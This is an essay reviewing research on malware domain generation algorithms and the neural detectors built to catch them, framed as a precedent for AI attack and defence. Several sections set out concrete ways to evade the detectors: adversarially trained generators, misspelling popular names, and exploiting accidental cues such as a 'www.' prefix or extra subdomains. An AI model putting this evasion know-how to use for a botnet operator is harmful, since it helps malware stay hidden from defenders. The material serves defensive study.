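# The contest over malware-generated domain names as a precedent for AI offence and defence in cybersecurity

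## How malware uses generated domain names and how detectors look for them

A domain generation algorithm (DGA) is a routine in malware that computes a long list of domain names. The malware then tries these domains to reach the person who controls it. Malware authors have used DGAs since about 2006, and defenders have tried to recognise the names for nearly as long. Defenders first did this by reverse-engineering the malware, and from 2016 they also used neural networks. Researchers soon began to test how easily a different generator could evade those networks. The contest is narrow, but it has produced years of measurements, which makes it a possible precedent for what happens when AI systems attack computer networks and other AI systems defend them.

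### How malware finds its operator

Infected machines, or bots, send spam, steal passwords or flood websites with traffic on instructions from a control server. An operator uses this server to command the whole collection of bots, called a botnet. Some botnets have had more than a million bots, and each one needs a way to reach the server.

The simplest arrangement is to write the server's location into the malware, either as a numeric internet address or as a domain name, which the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into one. This fails quickly because anyone who captures a copy of the malware can extract the location. Networks can then block it, and a registrar can suspend the name. In *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots*, Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues call this a single point of failure because the operator loses the entire botnet when defenders take down the one name.

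A generator does away with the fixed location. The malware and the operator hold the same routine and the same starting value, the seed, which is often just the date. The routine is deterministic, so both arrive at the same list without exchanging a message. Behind many of these lists Plohmann (2015), in *DGArchive*, a talk about a research archive at the German institute Fraunhofer FKIE, found a textbook formula for pseudo-random numbers, the linear congruential generator:

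Xₙ₊₁ = (a · Xₙ + c) mod m

Here a, c and m are constants, the seed supplies the first X, and each number determines the next. The generator divides a number by 26 and uses the remainder, which is between 0 and 25, to pick a letter. It then adds an ending such as .com to a series of these letters to make a domain name. A malware family is a group of samples that share code and, here, one generator. In seven families, including Cryptolocker and Necurs, one letter of the alphabet never appears, as would happen if the programmer divided by 25 instead of 26. Plohmann could not tell whether this was a mistake or deliberate.

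Some operators choose a seed that nobody can know in advance. Vranken (2022) notes in *Botnet Detection* that Torpig took a character from the day's most popular Twitter search, and Bedep used the European Central Bank's daily exchange rates. Defenders then cannot compute the domain names ahead of time, but the operator also has little time to register one.

When the seed is a date, the bot generally computes a new list of domain names each day and sends DNS queries for them one at a time. *Detection of Algorithmically Generated Domain Names used by Botnets*, by Spooren, Preuveneers and colleagues, gives `ajshufhsebnc.com` as an example of such a name. If nobody has registered the name, the lookup fails with NXDOMAIN, the DNS code for a name that does not exist, and the bot tries the next one. The operator, who can compute the same list days earlier, has already registered one or a few of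 the names and pointed them at the control server. When the bot reaches one of those, it connects and picks up its instructions. Because the list changes the next day, blocking yesterday's name does little to help a defender.

Conficker.C, a variant of a worm that spread in 2008 and 2009, shows how much generated domain names can favour a botnet's operator over the police. It computed 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .org), and each bot tried 500 of them. Vranken calculates that if the operator registers a single name, a given bot has a 1% chance per day of finding it and needs 100 days on average. In a botnet of a million machines, about 10,000 would still make contact on the first day, for the price of one registration. The police would have to register or check all 50,000 names every day.

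The operator needs only one generated name to stay open, so the defender must block or seize them all. Plohmann points out that domain names are also cheap compared with what a botnet earns. After a takedown of the Srizbi botnet in the winter of 2008, its operator regained control through the generator. But the shared list can also be used against the operator, and in the same period researchers used Torpig's generator to take that botnet away from its owners.

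### Four kinds of generator

Plohmann sorts generators by how they form domain names. The arithmetic, hash and word-list examples come from his talk, and the permutation example comes from Vranken.

| Kind | How the routine forms a name | Family | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Turns a sequence of computed numbers into characters | DirCrypt | `vlbqryjd.com` |
| Hash | Prints the output of a hash function such as MD5, in hexadecimal digits | Bamital | `b83ed4877eec1997fcc39b7ae590007a.info` |
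| Word list | Joins words from a built-in dictionary | Matsnu | `termacceptyear.com` |
| Permutation | Rearranges the letters of one base name, here "dotnetexplorer" | Volatile Cedar | `redotntexplore.com` |

Most known families are arithmetic-based. Word-list names are much harder to detect than hash names because they look like something a person might register. Vranken compared several classifiers on F1, a measure that falls when a classifier misses names or flags the wrong ones. The best result was 99.96% for a hash-based family and 83.61% for word-list families.

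### From reverse engineering to neural networks

In the oldest defence, an analyst takes a malware sample apart (reverse engineering), recovers the routine and the seed, and computes the names before the bots do. Defenders can then put the names on a blocklist, register them first, or point them at a harmless machine that stands in for the control server (a sinkhole). DGArchive computes these names on a large scale. In *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware*, Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues (2016) reimplemented the generators of 43 families and variants and found that the precomputed names identify a family reliably, partly because the lists hardly overlap. Leaving out Conficker, the archive held about 18.5 million names in September 2015, and Plohmann found only one that two families shared.

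This method is laborious because an analyst has to obtain a malware sample and analyse it, and a new seed makes the old list of domains useless. Antonakakis and colleagues add that operators can update their malware as often as every hour and encrypt the code that an analyst would need to see.

Researchers therefore tried to detect generators by the traffic they cause. Yadav and colleagues (2010) looked for machine-made names by how often single letters and pairs of letters occur, and in later work they added failed lookups and their timing. Antonakakis and colleagues built a system, Pleiades, that detects generators from failed lookups alone. It collects all failed lookups in a network over a period such as a day, then groups them once by similarity of the names (length, apparent randomness, letter frequencies) and once by which machines looked them up. The second grouping helps to exclude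 typing errors, which may look alike by chance but rarely come from the same set of machines. Pleiades combines the two groupings, discards groups that match a known generator or resemble popular websites, and treats what remains as evidence of a new generator. It then learns a statistical model of that generator's names and uses the model to search the infected machines' successful lookups for the control server. In 15 months at a large internet provider, Pleiades found twelve new generators without anyone having to take apart a malware sample. Six were variants of known generators, and nobody had reported the other six before.

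By 2016 neither blocklists nor grouping suited defenders who had to protect individual machines in real time. Woodbridge, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Domain Generation Algorithms with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, cited a review in which public blocklists covered less than 1.2% of the generators examined, while coverage by vendors' lists ranged from 0% to 99.5% depending on the family. Grouping needs a view of the whole network and often takes hours, and a security program on a laptop has neither that view nor that much time. Defenders wanted a detector that could judge a single name before the connection went through. Such a string-only detector ("context-less" in the literature) uses no side information, such as the timing of queries, registration data or the address to which a name resolves.

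Their detector takes the raw characters of a domain name and turns each into a vector, a row of 128 numbers set during training. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent network, reads the vectors in order and updates a running state. Gates control how much of the old state survives each new character, so a letter early in the name can still affect the result. A last layer turns the final state into a score between 0 (looks legitimate) and 1 (looks generated). The network learned which patterns matter, without anyone specifying them, from names on the Alexa list of the million most popular websites and about 750,000 generated names from thirty families. Scoring a name took 20 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop.

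The network's ability to detect a malware family depended heavily on its training data. It detected about a third of the names from Suppobox, a word-list family, and none from Matsnu. Woodbridge and colleagues attributed the difference to the training data containing about twenty times as many Suppobox names, enough for the dictionary words to repeat. In another test, they left ten families out of training. The network still detected 99% of the names from Fobber, whose random letters resemble those of other families, but missed every name from Beebone, which follows a rigid pattern of its own. It detected all the Beebone names once that family was back in the training data.

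*FANCI* (Schüppen, Teubert and colleagues, 2018) still uses the older method of choosing features by hand. It computes 21 properties of a name from a failed lookup, including its length, its share of vowels, the number of different characters and whether it ends in a valid top-level domain. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then labels the name. In a month of traffic on RWTH Aachen University's network, which included roughly 700 million failed lookups, the system found ten groups of generated names that were not in DGArchive.

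Spooren and colleagues tested both designs on the same data, 100,000 names from each of 26 generators. The neural network averaged 98.7% accuracy, and FANCI, which uses hand-made features, averaged 93.8%. The comparison slightly disadvantages FANCI, because the test names had no endings or subdomains for eight of its features to measure. The network did at least as well as FANCI on every generator.

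### Why false alarms govern deployment

Accuracy on a test set that is half generated names and half legitimate ones says little about a real network, where nearly everything is legitimate. Two separate rates are more useful:

- Detection rate = generated names flagged ÷ all generated names
- False alarm rate = legitimate names flagged ÷ all legitimate names

A detector gives each domain name a score, and the defender picks the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more legitimate names, so a detection rate is meaningful only alongside the false alarm rate. The LSTM of Woodbridge and colleagues reached a 90% detection rate with one false alarm per 10,000 legitimate names. At the same detection rate, a simpler model that used pairs of letters produced one false alarm per 550 legitimate names.

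How low the false alarm rate has to be depends on traffic. Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, tested a later neural detector on failed lookups that Siemens recorded in its company network in April 2019. There were about 373 million legitimate ones in that single month. A false alarm rate of 0.1%, which would look excellent in most applications of machine learning, gives

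373,000,000 × 0.001 = 373,000 false alarms,

or more than 12,000 a day. At that setting the detector caught 69.0% of generated names on average. Allowing a rate of 1% raised the figure to 89.5%, at the price of 3.7 million false alarms a month. Even the one in 10,000 that Woodbridge and colleagues reported would mean about 1,200 a day on this network.

Detection is difficult partly because legitimate failed lookups are so varied. Schüppen and colleagues trace them to typing errors, misconfigured devices and software that uses DNS for purposes other than ordinary lookups. Google's Chrome browser, for instance, looked up random names to check whether anyone was tampering with DNS answers. A name such as `kaqoeizerbo` is hard to distinguish from the output of an arithmetic generator because both are produced in much the same way.

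Suppose one machine in the Siemens network had an infection that tried 500 generated names in a day. At the 0.1% setting, the detector would flag about 345 of them, but it would also raise more than 12,000 false alarms on other machines, so fewer than 3 in 100 alarms would be real. An analyst checking them one by one would soon give up. Counting alarms per machine would make the infection much easier to spot, because the infected machine would have about 345, while a healthy one with 500 failed lookups would have half an alarm on average. This is why Drichel and colleagues say that string-only detectors should feed a system that weighs many results together, rather than decide on a single name.

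Pleiades had already shown the benefit of using more failed lookups per decision. According to Schüppen and colleagues, its false alarm rate was between 0.1% and 1.4% with five lookups and between 0% and 0.2% with ten. That test covered only four malware families and used the 10,000 most popular websites as its legitimate names, which are tidier than the names in real failed lookups. False alarms also cluster in practice, because a misconfigured printer will repeat the same failed lookup all day. The half-alarm figure is therefore too low for some machines, but the gap is wide enough to remain despite a good deal of such noise.

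### Three readings of the contest

All these results come from generators whose creators had apparently made no attempt to fool a neural network. An evasive generator, designed so that detectors classify its names as legitimate, is harder to defend against, because lowering the threshold enough to catch it would produce hundreds of thousands of false alarms. The contest that followed can be read in three ways as a precedent for AI attack and defence more generally. On one reading, evasion is easier than detection, because very simple changes to a name defeat a detector that took large amounts of data to train. On another, hardened detectors can withstand evasion, because defenders can train them on names built to fool them and can also use side information. On the third, attackers had little reason to take part, since most malware authors seem to have kept generators that the detectors already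 catch.

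## The view that evasion is cheaper than detection

A program altered to evade a malware detector still has to work. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, call this perhaps the greatest challenge in fooling such a detector, because changing one byte can make a program crash. A domain name has no code to break. Drichel and colleagues list what an operator needs from a generated name: it should get past the detector, follow the rules for domain names, be unregistered, and rarely be generated twice. It does not have to fool a person, since users never see the names their machines look up. The defender is much more constrained, because false alarms limit how many names a detector can flag.

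This view rests on this difference in freedom. Three teams each built an evasive generator and found that published detectors missed many of its names: Peck, Nie and colleagues (*CharBot*, 2019), Sidi, Nadler and Shabtai (*MaskDGA*, 2019), and Spooren and colleagues. Peck and colleagues also suspect that every detector that examines only the domain name itself has this weakness, however it is trained.

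### A generator trained against a detector

The earliest of these generators, *DeepDGA* (Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar, 2016), came from the people who had built the LSTM detector. It used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces fakes and the other tries to tell them from real examples. They made the pair by splitting a single network that compressed names from the Alexa list into a short row of numbers and rebuilt the names from it. The rebuilding half became the generator, which took random numbers as input, and the compressing half became the detector, with a yes-or-no layer added on top. In each round, the detector learned to separate the generator's names from real ones, and the generator then adjusted until its names passed. After three rounds the names stopped getting harder to detect. Typical results were `thellehm`, `laner` and `statpottxy`.

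This attack needs a list of legitimate names but no knowledge of the detector it will face. Anderson and colleagues therefore tested it on a detector that had not been used in the contest, a random forest that relied on hand-made features such as length and the ratio of vowels to consonants. They trained the forest on 10,000 names each from DeepDGA, ten ordinary generators and the Alexa list. It caught 48% of DeepDGA's names. They write that it caught 98% of names from the next-hardest families, which would make DeepDGA 25 times better at avoiding detection. Their table, however, lists detection rates of 85% for pykspa and 96% for simda and kraken_v2. By those figures, the forest missed 52% of DeepDGA's names and 15% of pykspa's, so DeepDGA was about three and a half times better at avoiding detection.

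That is still a wide gap, especially since the forest had already trained on DeepDGA's output. But when Anderson and colleagues trained another forest solely to separate DeepDGA's names from the Alexa list, it missed only about 1 in 14. The forest in the main test seems to have detected DeepDGA less well because it was trained on ten other families at the same time.

Sidi and colleagues doubt that a real botnet could use DeepDGA, because short, readable names are already taken or cost more to register. For example, laner.com belonged to Laner Electric Supply. They also had trouble running the published code, which at first kept producing a small set of similar names. But when Peck and colleagues checked 500 DeepDGA names, 499 were available. The two groups were probably looking at different output. The names in Peck's test averaged more than 20 characters, compared with about 14 for the Alexa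 list, while most of Anderson's printed examples have fewer than ten. A detector can learn this difference in length very easily.

### Imitating what a detector measures

Spooren and colleagues built their generator, DeceptionDGA, without a neural network, but they needed to know how the detector works. They used the published features of FANCI, the random-forest system described above, and designed the generator to produce names with ordinary values on those features, which they took from the Alexa list. They built it in steps and measured two detectors at each step, a random forest using FANCI's features and the LSTM network of Woodbridge and colleagues.

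| Version | What the names copy from popular websites | Accuracy, random forest | Accuracy, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing (random letters) | 98.7% | 100% |
| 1 | Length | 87.3% | 99.3% |
| 2 | Length and share of vowels | 71.5% | 94.9% |
| 3 | Length and how often each character occurs | 72.2% | 92.9% |
| 4 | Length and how often each character follows another | 59.9% | 85.5% |

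Half the test names were legitimate, so guessing would score 50%. On 26 real malware families, the same two detectors had averaged about 94% and 98.7%. Against the final version of the generator, the forest flagged 60% of the generated names but also 40% of the legitimate ones, which makes it useless. The generator achieved this while imitating only 22 of the 33 feature values the forest used.

The accuracy figures are worse for the defender than they look, because both detectors had already trained on DeceptionDGA. Spooren and colleagues split the names into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, as they had done for the real families. The network therefore scored 85.5% after training on about 80,000 names from DeceptionDGA. Doubling the size of its internal state, or training it for 50% longer, raised the score only to about 86%.

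The attack also worked on an LSTM, which it did not target. Woodbridge and colleagues had suggested that an adversary would struggle to evade an LSTM without its training data, since nobody chooses its features by hand. Spooren and colleagues designed their attack against the forest and copied statistics from the Alexa list, not from the detectors' training data, in which the legitimate names were a sample of registrations under a single top-level domain. The LSTM still lost 13 percentage points, presumably because it had learned some of the same letter statistics that FANCI's designers had specified. It held up better than the forest, catching 87.1% of the generated names, but it also flagged 16% of the legitimate ones, which is too many for any company to accept.

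### Attacking a stand-in for the detector

With MaskDGA, the attacker doesn't need to know the target's features. Sidi and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see or query the defender's detector, but who can train a substitute detector using public lists of generated names and published designs. MaskDGA is an add-on to an existing generator. For each name, it uses the substitute to calculate which character changes would push the score furthest towards "legitimate", and makes those changes in half of the positions. The attacker relies on transferability, the tendency of inputs that fool one model to fool others trained for the same task.

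Sidi and colleagues made the substitute smaller than its targets and trained it on less data, but the attack still transferred well. Across four published neural detectors, the average F1 score fell from 0.977 to 0.495, and the share of generated names that the detectors missed rose from 2.5% to 42.5%. Long strings of random characters were the hardest to disguise. After the changes, the detectors still averaged an F1 of 0.77 on names from the Corebot family, compared with about 0.5 on names from the word-list family Suppobox.

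The control experiment, in which Sidi and colleagues replaced half of the characters at random without a substitute model to guide them, may be more informative than the attack. The four detectors missed 22% of these names on average, so about half of the attack's damage required no machine learning. Sidi and colleagues conclude that the detectors had memorised the patterns of known families, so almost any departure from those patterns impairs detection. The Woodbridge network's failure on Beebone, a family left out of its training data, fits this explanation.

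The 42.5% figure is probably too high for names that would work in practice, because an operator could not have registered many of the altered names. The registered part of a domain name can contain only letters, digits and hyphens, as Drichel and colleagues explain, but MaskDGA inserted underscores freely. It did so because legitimate names in the dataset sometimes contained underscores and generated names never did, so the substitute treated an underscore as strong evidence of legitimacy. Three of the five altered names that Sidi and colleagues print contain at least one underscore. The random control also used underscores, and Sidi and colleagues do not report how either attack performs without them.

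Still, the underscore illustrates a real problem. A detector learns any difference between its two sets of training names, including accidental ones, and an attacker who finds an accidental difference can exploit it. In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) found heavy biases in string-only detectors with accuracies above 99.9%. These biases made evasion trivial, and removing them made the detectors considerably worse. Drichel and colleagues add that, in some cases, changing a name's ending, for example to .com, was enough to make a detector miss a name it had confidently detected.

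Drichel and colleagues also measured how little an attacker has to change in a white-box attack, where the attacker can inspect all of the network's internal values. Few criminals would have that access. Changing one well-chosen character in each generated name made an ordinary detector miss 94% of them, and changing two made it miss 99.5%. Of the 32 white-box attacks they tried, 19 raised the miss rate to about 100%. The detector was trained on real failed lookups rather than a list of popular websites, so the result does not depend on the tidy data that critics fault in the earlier experiments.

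### Misspelling popular names

CharBot needs no knowledge of any detector, no access to one and no substitute model of one. It takes a name from a list of popular websites, replaces two characters at random and adds a domain ending. Peck and colleagues compare this to typosquatting, in which a fraudster registers a name such as g0ogle.com and hopes people will not notice the zero. They were surprised that the trick worked on software, because they had expected it to fool only people.

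Changing two characters is a compromise. The detectors caught even fewer names when only one character was changed, but more of those names were already registered. With two changes, all 500 names in a sample were available to register. With more than two, the names began to look random.

Peck and colleagues tested three detectors: a close relative of the Woodbridge network, a random forest with 26 hand-made features, and FANCI. They trained each one on a million Alexa names and a million generated names that had appeared in real traffic. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the neural network caught 96.79% of ordinary generated names but only 5.58% of CharBot's, and the forest caught 85.72% and 1.69%. When the false alarm rate was raised to 1%, the network still caught only 15.50% of CharBot's names and the forest 27.59%. FANCI could not reach a false alarm rate of 0.1% on this data at any setting,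 and at 1% it caught 3.05% of CharBot's names.

CharBot misspells names from the Alexa list, which also supplied the detectors' training examples of legitimate names, so its success might depend on that overlap. To test this, Peck and colleagues retrained the detectors on a different million legitimate names from successful real DNS queries, only 537 of which were also on the Alexa list. Detection of CharBot at the 0.1% rate rose to 15.25% for the network and 18.80% for the forest. They read this as evidence that the attack transfers to detectors trained on other names, and most of CharBot's names did still get through. But the forest's detection rate had risen elevenfold, which suggests that copying the detectors' own list had accounted for part of CharBot's success. The choice of legitimate names matters even more than this test indicates, since *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of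 DGA Classifiers* (2020) reports far higher detection of CharBot by detectors trained on real failed lookups.

Despite that result, *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) still presents CharBot and DeepDGA as examples of how botnet operators can get around detectors.

### What retraining recovered

A defender who knows about an evasive generator can add its names to the training data. Peck and colleagues tried this with three generators, one at a time. They added 100,000 names from a generator, retrained each detector, and tested it on 10,000 fresh names from the same source. These are the detection rates at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, with the Alexa list as the legitimate names:

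| Generator | Neural network, before | Neural network, after | Random forest, before | Random forest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDGA | 33.98% | 98.35% | 6.61% | 46.55% |
| DeceptionDGA | 4.02% | 40.29% | 1.38% | 1.34% |
| CharBot | 5.58% | 55.19% | 1.69% | 1.84% |

DeepDGA took the most machine learning to build, but its names were the easiest to learn. After retraining, the network caught nearly all of them but missed almost half of CharBot's. Results for MaskDGA are consistent with this, although Sidi and colleagues used a different measure and did not fix the false alarm rate. Retraining on just 2,000 of MaskDGA's names brought the four detectors' F1 scores back to between 0.80 and 0.96.

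There are a few possible reasons. DeepDGA's names were unusually long in this test, so a detector could have caught many of them on length alone. CharBot's names are as long as the names that they misspell. DeepDGA also chooses the character at each position independently of the others, as Sidi and colleagues point out, and this can leave combinations that no person would pick. Most of a CharBot name, by contrast, is a real name that some person did pick. The amount of variety differs as well. Peck and colleagues estimate how many different names CharBot can produce from n popular names of length ℓ, with k changed characters and an alphabet of m symbols:

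n × (ways to choose k positions out of ℓ) × (m − 1)ᵏ

For 10,000 popular names of 16 characters, two changes and 40 symbols, this is 10,000 × 120 × 39², or about 1.8 billion.

Training the network on one generator's names did not help it equally against the others. Training on CharBot's names raised its detection of DeepDGA from 34% to 92.54%, while training on DeepDGA's names raised its detection of CharBot only from 5.58% to 12.39%. A defender who had prepared only for DeepDGA, the sophisticated attack, would still have missed most of the names from CharBot, the simple one. Sidi and colleagues found a similar gap between their two attacks. After retraining on MaskDGA, three of their four detectors did worse against DeepDGA than before.

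Drichel and colleagues later found the same ordering with a detector trained on real failed lookups. It missed 25% of a sample of DeepDGA's names and 74% of DeceptionDGA's. Hardening the detector against their own white-box attacks reduced the miss rate for DeepDGA to 18% but did not change the rate for DeceptionDGA.

The table has some weak points. For the network trained on DeepDGA, Peck and colleagues print identical detection rates at false alarm rates of 0.1% and 1%, which looks like a copying error. The conclusion probably still holds, because with the other set of legitimate names the same retraining raised detection of DeepDGA from 6.18% to 94.51%. The forest's result on CharBot is more doubtful. On the Alexa data, retraining raised its detection rate only from 1.69% to 1.84% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but from 27.59% to 64.33% at 1%. With the other legitimate names, detection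 rose from 18.80% to 43.47% at the 0.1% rate. The forest had evidently learned a good deal about CharBot, but little of it showed at the stricter rate on the Alexa data.

Peck and colleagues conclude that retraining is not a viable defence, but they had in mind a detector that blocks a connection based on one name. A retrained detector that lets 45% of names through cannot do that job, though it might still contribute to a system that weighs many names together. The 55% it catches is not very far below the 69.0% that the detector of Drichel and colleagues averaged on ordinary malware in the Siemens traffic at the same false alarm rate, although the comparison is rough because the data differ. Retraining also did little harm, lowering detection of ordinary generated names from 96.79% to 95.50%.

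### The argument from matching distributions

Peck and colleagues speculate that detectors did poorly even after retraining because CharBot's domain names do not contain the information a detector would need. CharBot makes small typing errors in legitimate names, so its output should have almost the same statistics as the legitimate names. Any large collection of legitimate names should have roughly those statistics too. If so, neither different training data nor a better network will help. The poor results may instead mean that the detectors were not good enough.

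The idea is easiest to assess in its exact form. A string-only detector amounts to a set A of strings that it flags. Let P(A) be the share of legitimate names that fall in the set, and Q(A) the share of generated names that do. Then P(A) is the false alarm rate and Q(A) is the detection rate. If a generator produces names with exactly the same probabilities as legitimate names occur, P and Q are the same distribution, and

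Q(A) = P(A) for every possible set A.

If generated names matched the distribution of legitimate ones exactly, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would catch only 0.1% of them, the same as flagging names at random. This holds for every possible detector, so more training data or computing power would not help. Retraining on the generated names would do harm, because it would teach the detector to flag legitimate ones. Anderson and colleagues warned in 2016 that, because their generator aims to match the real distribution, careless use of its names in training could raise the false alarm rate.

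Real generators match only approximately, and the argument extends to them. Statisticians call the largest possible difference between Q(A) and P(A), over all sets A, the total variation distance. Writing it as D gives

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + D.

The best reason to think the contest favours evasion is that the operator's imitation can be far from perfect. To catch 90% of a generator's names at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a defender needs D to be at least 89.9%, which means the two kinds of name must hardly overlap. Even a moderate overlap lets many names through, and a bot needs only one of them to work.

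Even researchers who defend the detectors accept the principle. Drichel and colleagues note that an attacker with full access and no limit on changes will eventually produce names that follow the true distribution of legitimate ones, and that a detector should classify such names as legitimate. But they conclude that high miss rates against such an attacker are weak evidence of the danger in practice.

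### What the argument assumes

The mathematics is sound, but one of its conditions is that generators come close to legitimate names, and the same inequality shows that the ones tested so far do not come very close. After retraining, the neural network caught 81.08% of CharBot's names at a false alarm rate of 1%, so the distance D between CharBot's names and the Alexa list must be at least 80%. Peck and colleagues support their explanation with graphs that show CharBot near the Alexa list on six features, including the variety of characters in a name and how common its letter pairs are. But two sets of names can match on each feature separately and still differ in how the features combine, and a network that reads the whole string can detect such combinations.

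The results for DeceptionDGA show how misleading one detector's failure can be. The random forest flagged 60% of its names and 40% of legitimate names, a difference of 20 points. On the same strings, the neural network flagged 87.1% and 16.0%, a difference of 71 points. Someone who tested only the forest might have concluded that the names were nearly indistinguishable from legitimate ones, when the forest's features caused most of the problem. A stronger detector might widen the difference further. Peck and colleagues suggest exploring larger models and training that creates new adversarial names at every step.

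The argument applies only if the generator matches the legitimate names that the detector receives. CharBot and DeceptionDGA both copy the names of popular websites, but a detector that monitors failed lookups receives a very different mix of legitimate names. To match that mix, the operator would need a sample of failed lookups from a large network, which is much harder to get than a public list of websites. CharBot does have one advantage here, because real users mistype the names of popular websites and their errors look just like its output.

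The same problem limits the simplest defence that Peck and colleagues consider, which is to flag any name that differs from a popular one by one or two characters. Their stronger objection to it is that an operator can switch to a different list of legitimate names. Their other objection, that there are too many possible misspellings to store, is weak. A defender could store each popular name with every pair of characters blanked out, about 120 versions of a 16-character name, and check incoming names in the same way. A million popular names would need roughly 120 million entries, which an ordinary server can hold. The filter would, however, also flag every honest typing error of one or two characters.

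The view also depends on the operator being able to register names that match legitimate ones. A generator that perfectly imitated the names of working websites would produce many that are already owned. CharBot makes two changes to a name rather than one because the results are more likely to be unregistered, although this measurably reduces evasion. The conflict between evasion and registration is milder where the detector reads only failed lookups, because most of the legitimate names there are also unregistered.

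Finally, the argument concerns what a detector can learn from the domain names alone, and most defenders can see more than that. Even a perfect imitation does not hide how many lookups fail, when they happen, or which machines make them. Peck and colleagues and Sidi and colleagues both recommend that detectors use such side information. Repeated lookups can also expose an imperfect imitation. If the bot in the Siemens example tried 500 of CharBot's names in a day, a detector that caught only 5.58% of them would still raise about 28 alarms on that machine, compared with half an alarm on average on a healthy one. An analyst could probably see the difference.

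The operator can respond by trying fewer names. Sidi and colleagues note that Torpig and Matsnu generate no more than three a day, which makes them easier to take down but much less noticeable. At CharBot's detection rate, a bot looking up three names a day would set off an alarm about once every six days.

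## The view that hardened detectors can hold

Defenders reply that most of these attacks succeeded against detectors that had trained on the wrong names. A research group at RWTH Aachen University makes this case most fully in studies from 2020, 2023 and 2024, which used failed lookups from its own campus and from Siemens. The group argues that a detector is much harder to evade after training on realistic traffic and on attacks. Other researchers give detectors side information as well as the name, because an operator cannot change it as freely as the name's spelling.

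### Training on real failed lookups

Drichel and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on evasive generators and found that 12 used artificial data, usually lists of popular websites. The exceptions were CharBot and MaskDGA. The real names in the CharBot tests came from successful lookups. Few of the papers tested the defence thoroughly. Five did not harden a detector, four tested a hardened detector only on the attack it had trained on, and the other five also tested it on one or two other attacks.

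*Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* measures how much the choice of names matters. The Aachen researchers and two colleagues at Siemens trained four detectors on ordinary generated names and on failed lookups recorded at the university in early summer 2017. They then tested the detectors on 150,000 names each from CharBot and DeceptionDGA, neither of which had been in the training data, and on legitimate failed lookups from that autumn. These are the detection rates at two false alarm rates:

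| Detector | CharBot, at 1% | CharBot, at 0.1% | DeceptionDGA, at 1% | DeceptionDGA, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANCI (random forest) | 98.1% | 94.3% | 99.99% | 98.9% |
| LSTM network | 98.6% | 80.8% | 99.95% | 80.6% |
| Convolutional network | 99.0% | 94.1% | 99.99% | 95.2% |
| Residual network | 98.8% | 92.1% | 99.96% | 93.7% |

The improvement is very large, since a close relative of this LSTM network had caught 5.58% of CharBot's names when Peck and colleagues trained it on the Alexa list. FANCI did best against DeceptionDGA at the stricter setting, even though Spooren and colleagues had designed DeceptionDGA to defeat it.

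Drichel and colleagues later summarised these results as detection rates of over 99%, which overstates them. The figure holds for DeceptionDGA at a false alarm rate of 1%, but three of the four detectors fell just short of it on CharBot. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, detection rates ranged from 81% to 99%. The 2020 paper was also more cautious, stating that training on failed lookups does not make a detector robust in general and only makes the attacker's work harder.

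### Cues that an attacker can remove

Three years later, Drichel and Meyer examined what the residual network had learned. They estimated how much each character of a name contributed to the network's decision, grouped names with similar patterns, and inspected the groups by hand. They found five accidental cues, all caused by the way researchers assemble training data.

The largest cue was the number of dots. A legitimate failed lookup often has a long string of subdomains, because office software and misconfigured devices look up names like `printer.floor2.example.com`. The legitimate training names had 7.12 dots on average, while the generated ones had 1.08 and never more than two. The total length of the name, a second cue, mostly followed from the number of dots. But whoever registers a domain can put any subdomains in front of it for free, so an operator can remove both cues at will.

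A third cue was even easier to exploit. Drichel and Meyer put "www." in front of 585,907 generated names that the network had caught, and the network then missed 74% of them. Only 3,382 legitimate names and 183 generated ones in the training data began this way, but the imbalance led the network to treat the prefix as strong evidence of legitimacy. Drichel and Meyer confirmed that the LSTM and convolutional networks had the same weaknesses.

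The fourth cue was the domain name's ending. Drichel and Meyer retrained the network without any names from the Mirai family, which end in .online, .support or .tech. The network caught every .online name and missed every .support name, although the same routine had produced both. Leaving out Mirai had removed .support from the training data, and the network tended to classify names with unfamiliar endings as legitimate. It caught the .tech names by luck, because they end in the same two letters as Swiss .ch domains, which were far more common among the generated names than among the legitimate ones.

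The fifth cue did not help attackers, but it made the detector look better than it was. About 7.6% of the legitimate names were invalid and could never have resolved, while every generated name was valid. Many legitimate names also contained the university's own domain, which a network can memorise.

Drichel and Meyer then removed the cues step by step. In this table, the registered part is the label an operator has to register, such as "example" in `www.example.com`.

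| What the network reads | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole names, as in earlier work | 99.98% | 0.26% |
| Whole names, valid only, one for each registered part | 98.07% | 4.24% |
| The same, without endings | 97.95% | 7.13% |
| Registered part and ending | 93.70% | 7.56% |
| Registered part only | 88.82% | 10.54% |

A false alarm rate of 10.5% would be useless, but these tests use each registered part only once, while real traffic repeats the same harmless ones constantly. On 311 million failed lookups from Siemens, a neural network given only the registered part of each name caught 85.7% of generated names at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and roughly 67% to 78% at rates between 0.1% and 0.2%.

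The restricted network misses some families because they are recognisable only by the rest of the name. In the cross-validation tests, it detected no names from two of them, Redyms and Ud3. Drichel and Meyer therefore suggest running it alongside a network that reads whole names. If only the restricted network flags a name, someone may be exploiting the cues. This is a sensible precaution, but Drichel and colleagues adapted their later attacks to target both networks at once and reliably evaded the pair.

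### Why DeceptionDGA went from caught to missed

The restricted network did far worse against DeceptionDGA than the 2020 results suggested. Its 74% miss rate in the 2024 study by Drichel and colleagues came from the first of five training runs, and the average was 76.6%. In 2020, a residual network missed 0.04% at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 6.3% at a rate of 0.1%.

The 2020 and 2024 tests used the same type of network and took legitimate names from the same university. The threshold probably does not explain the gap either. The 2024 miss rates appear to use the network's default threshold, which gave Drichel and Meyer's similar detector a false alarm rate of 0.5% on Siemens traffic. That rate lies between those of the two settings in the 2020 test.

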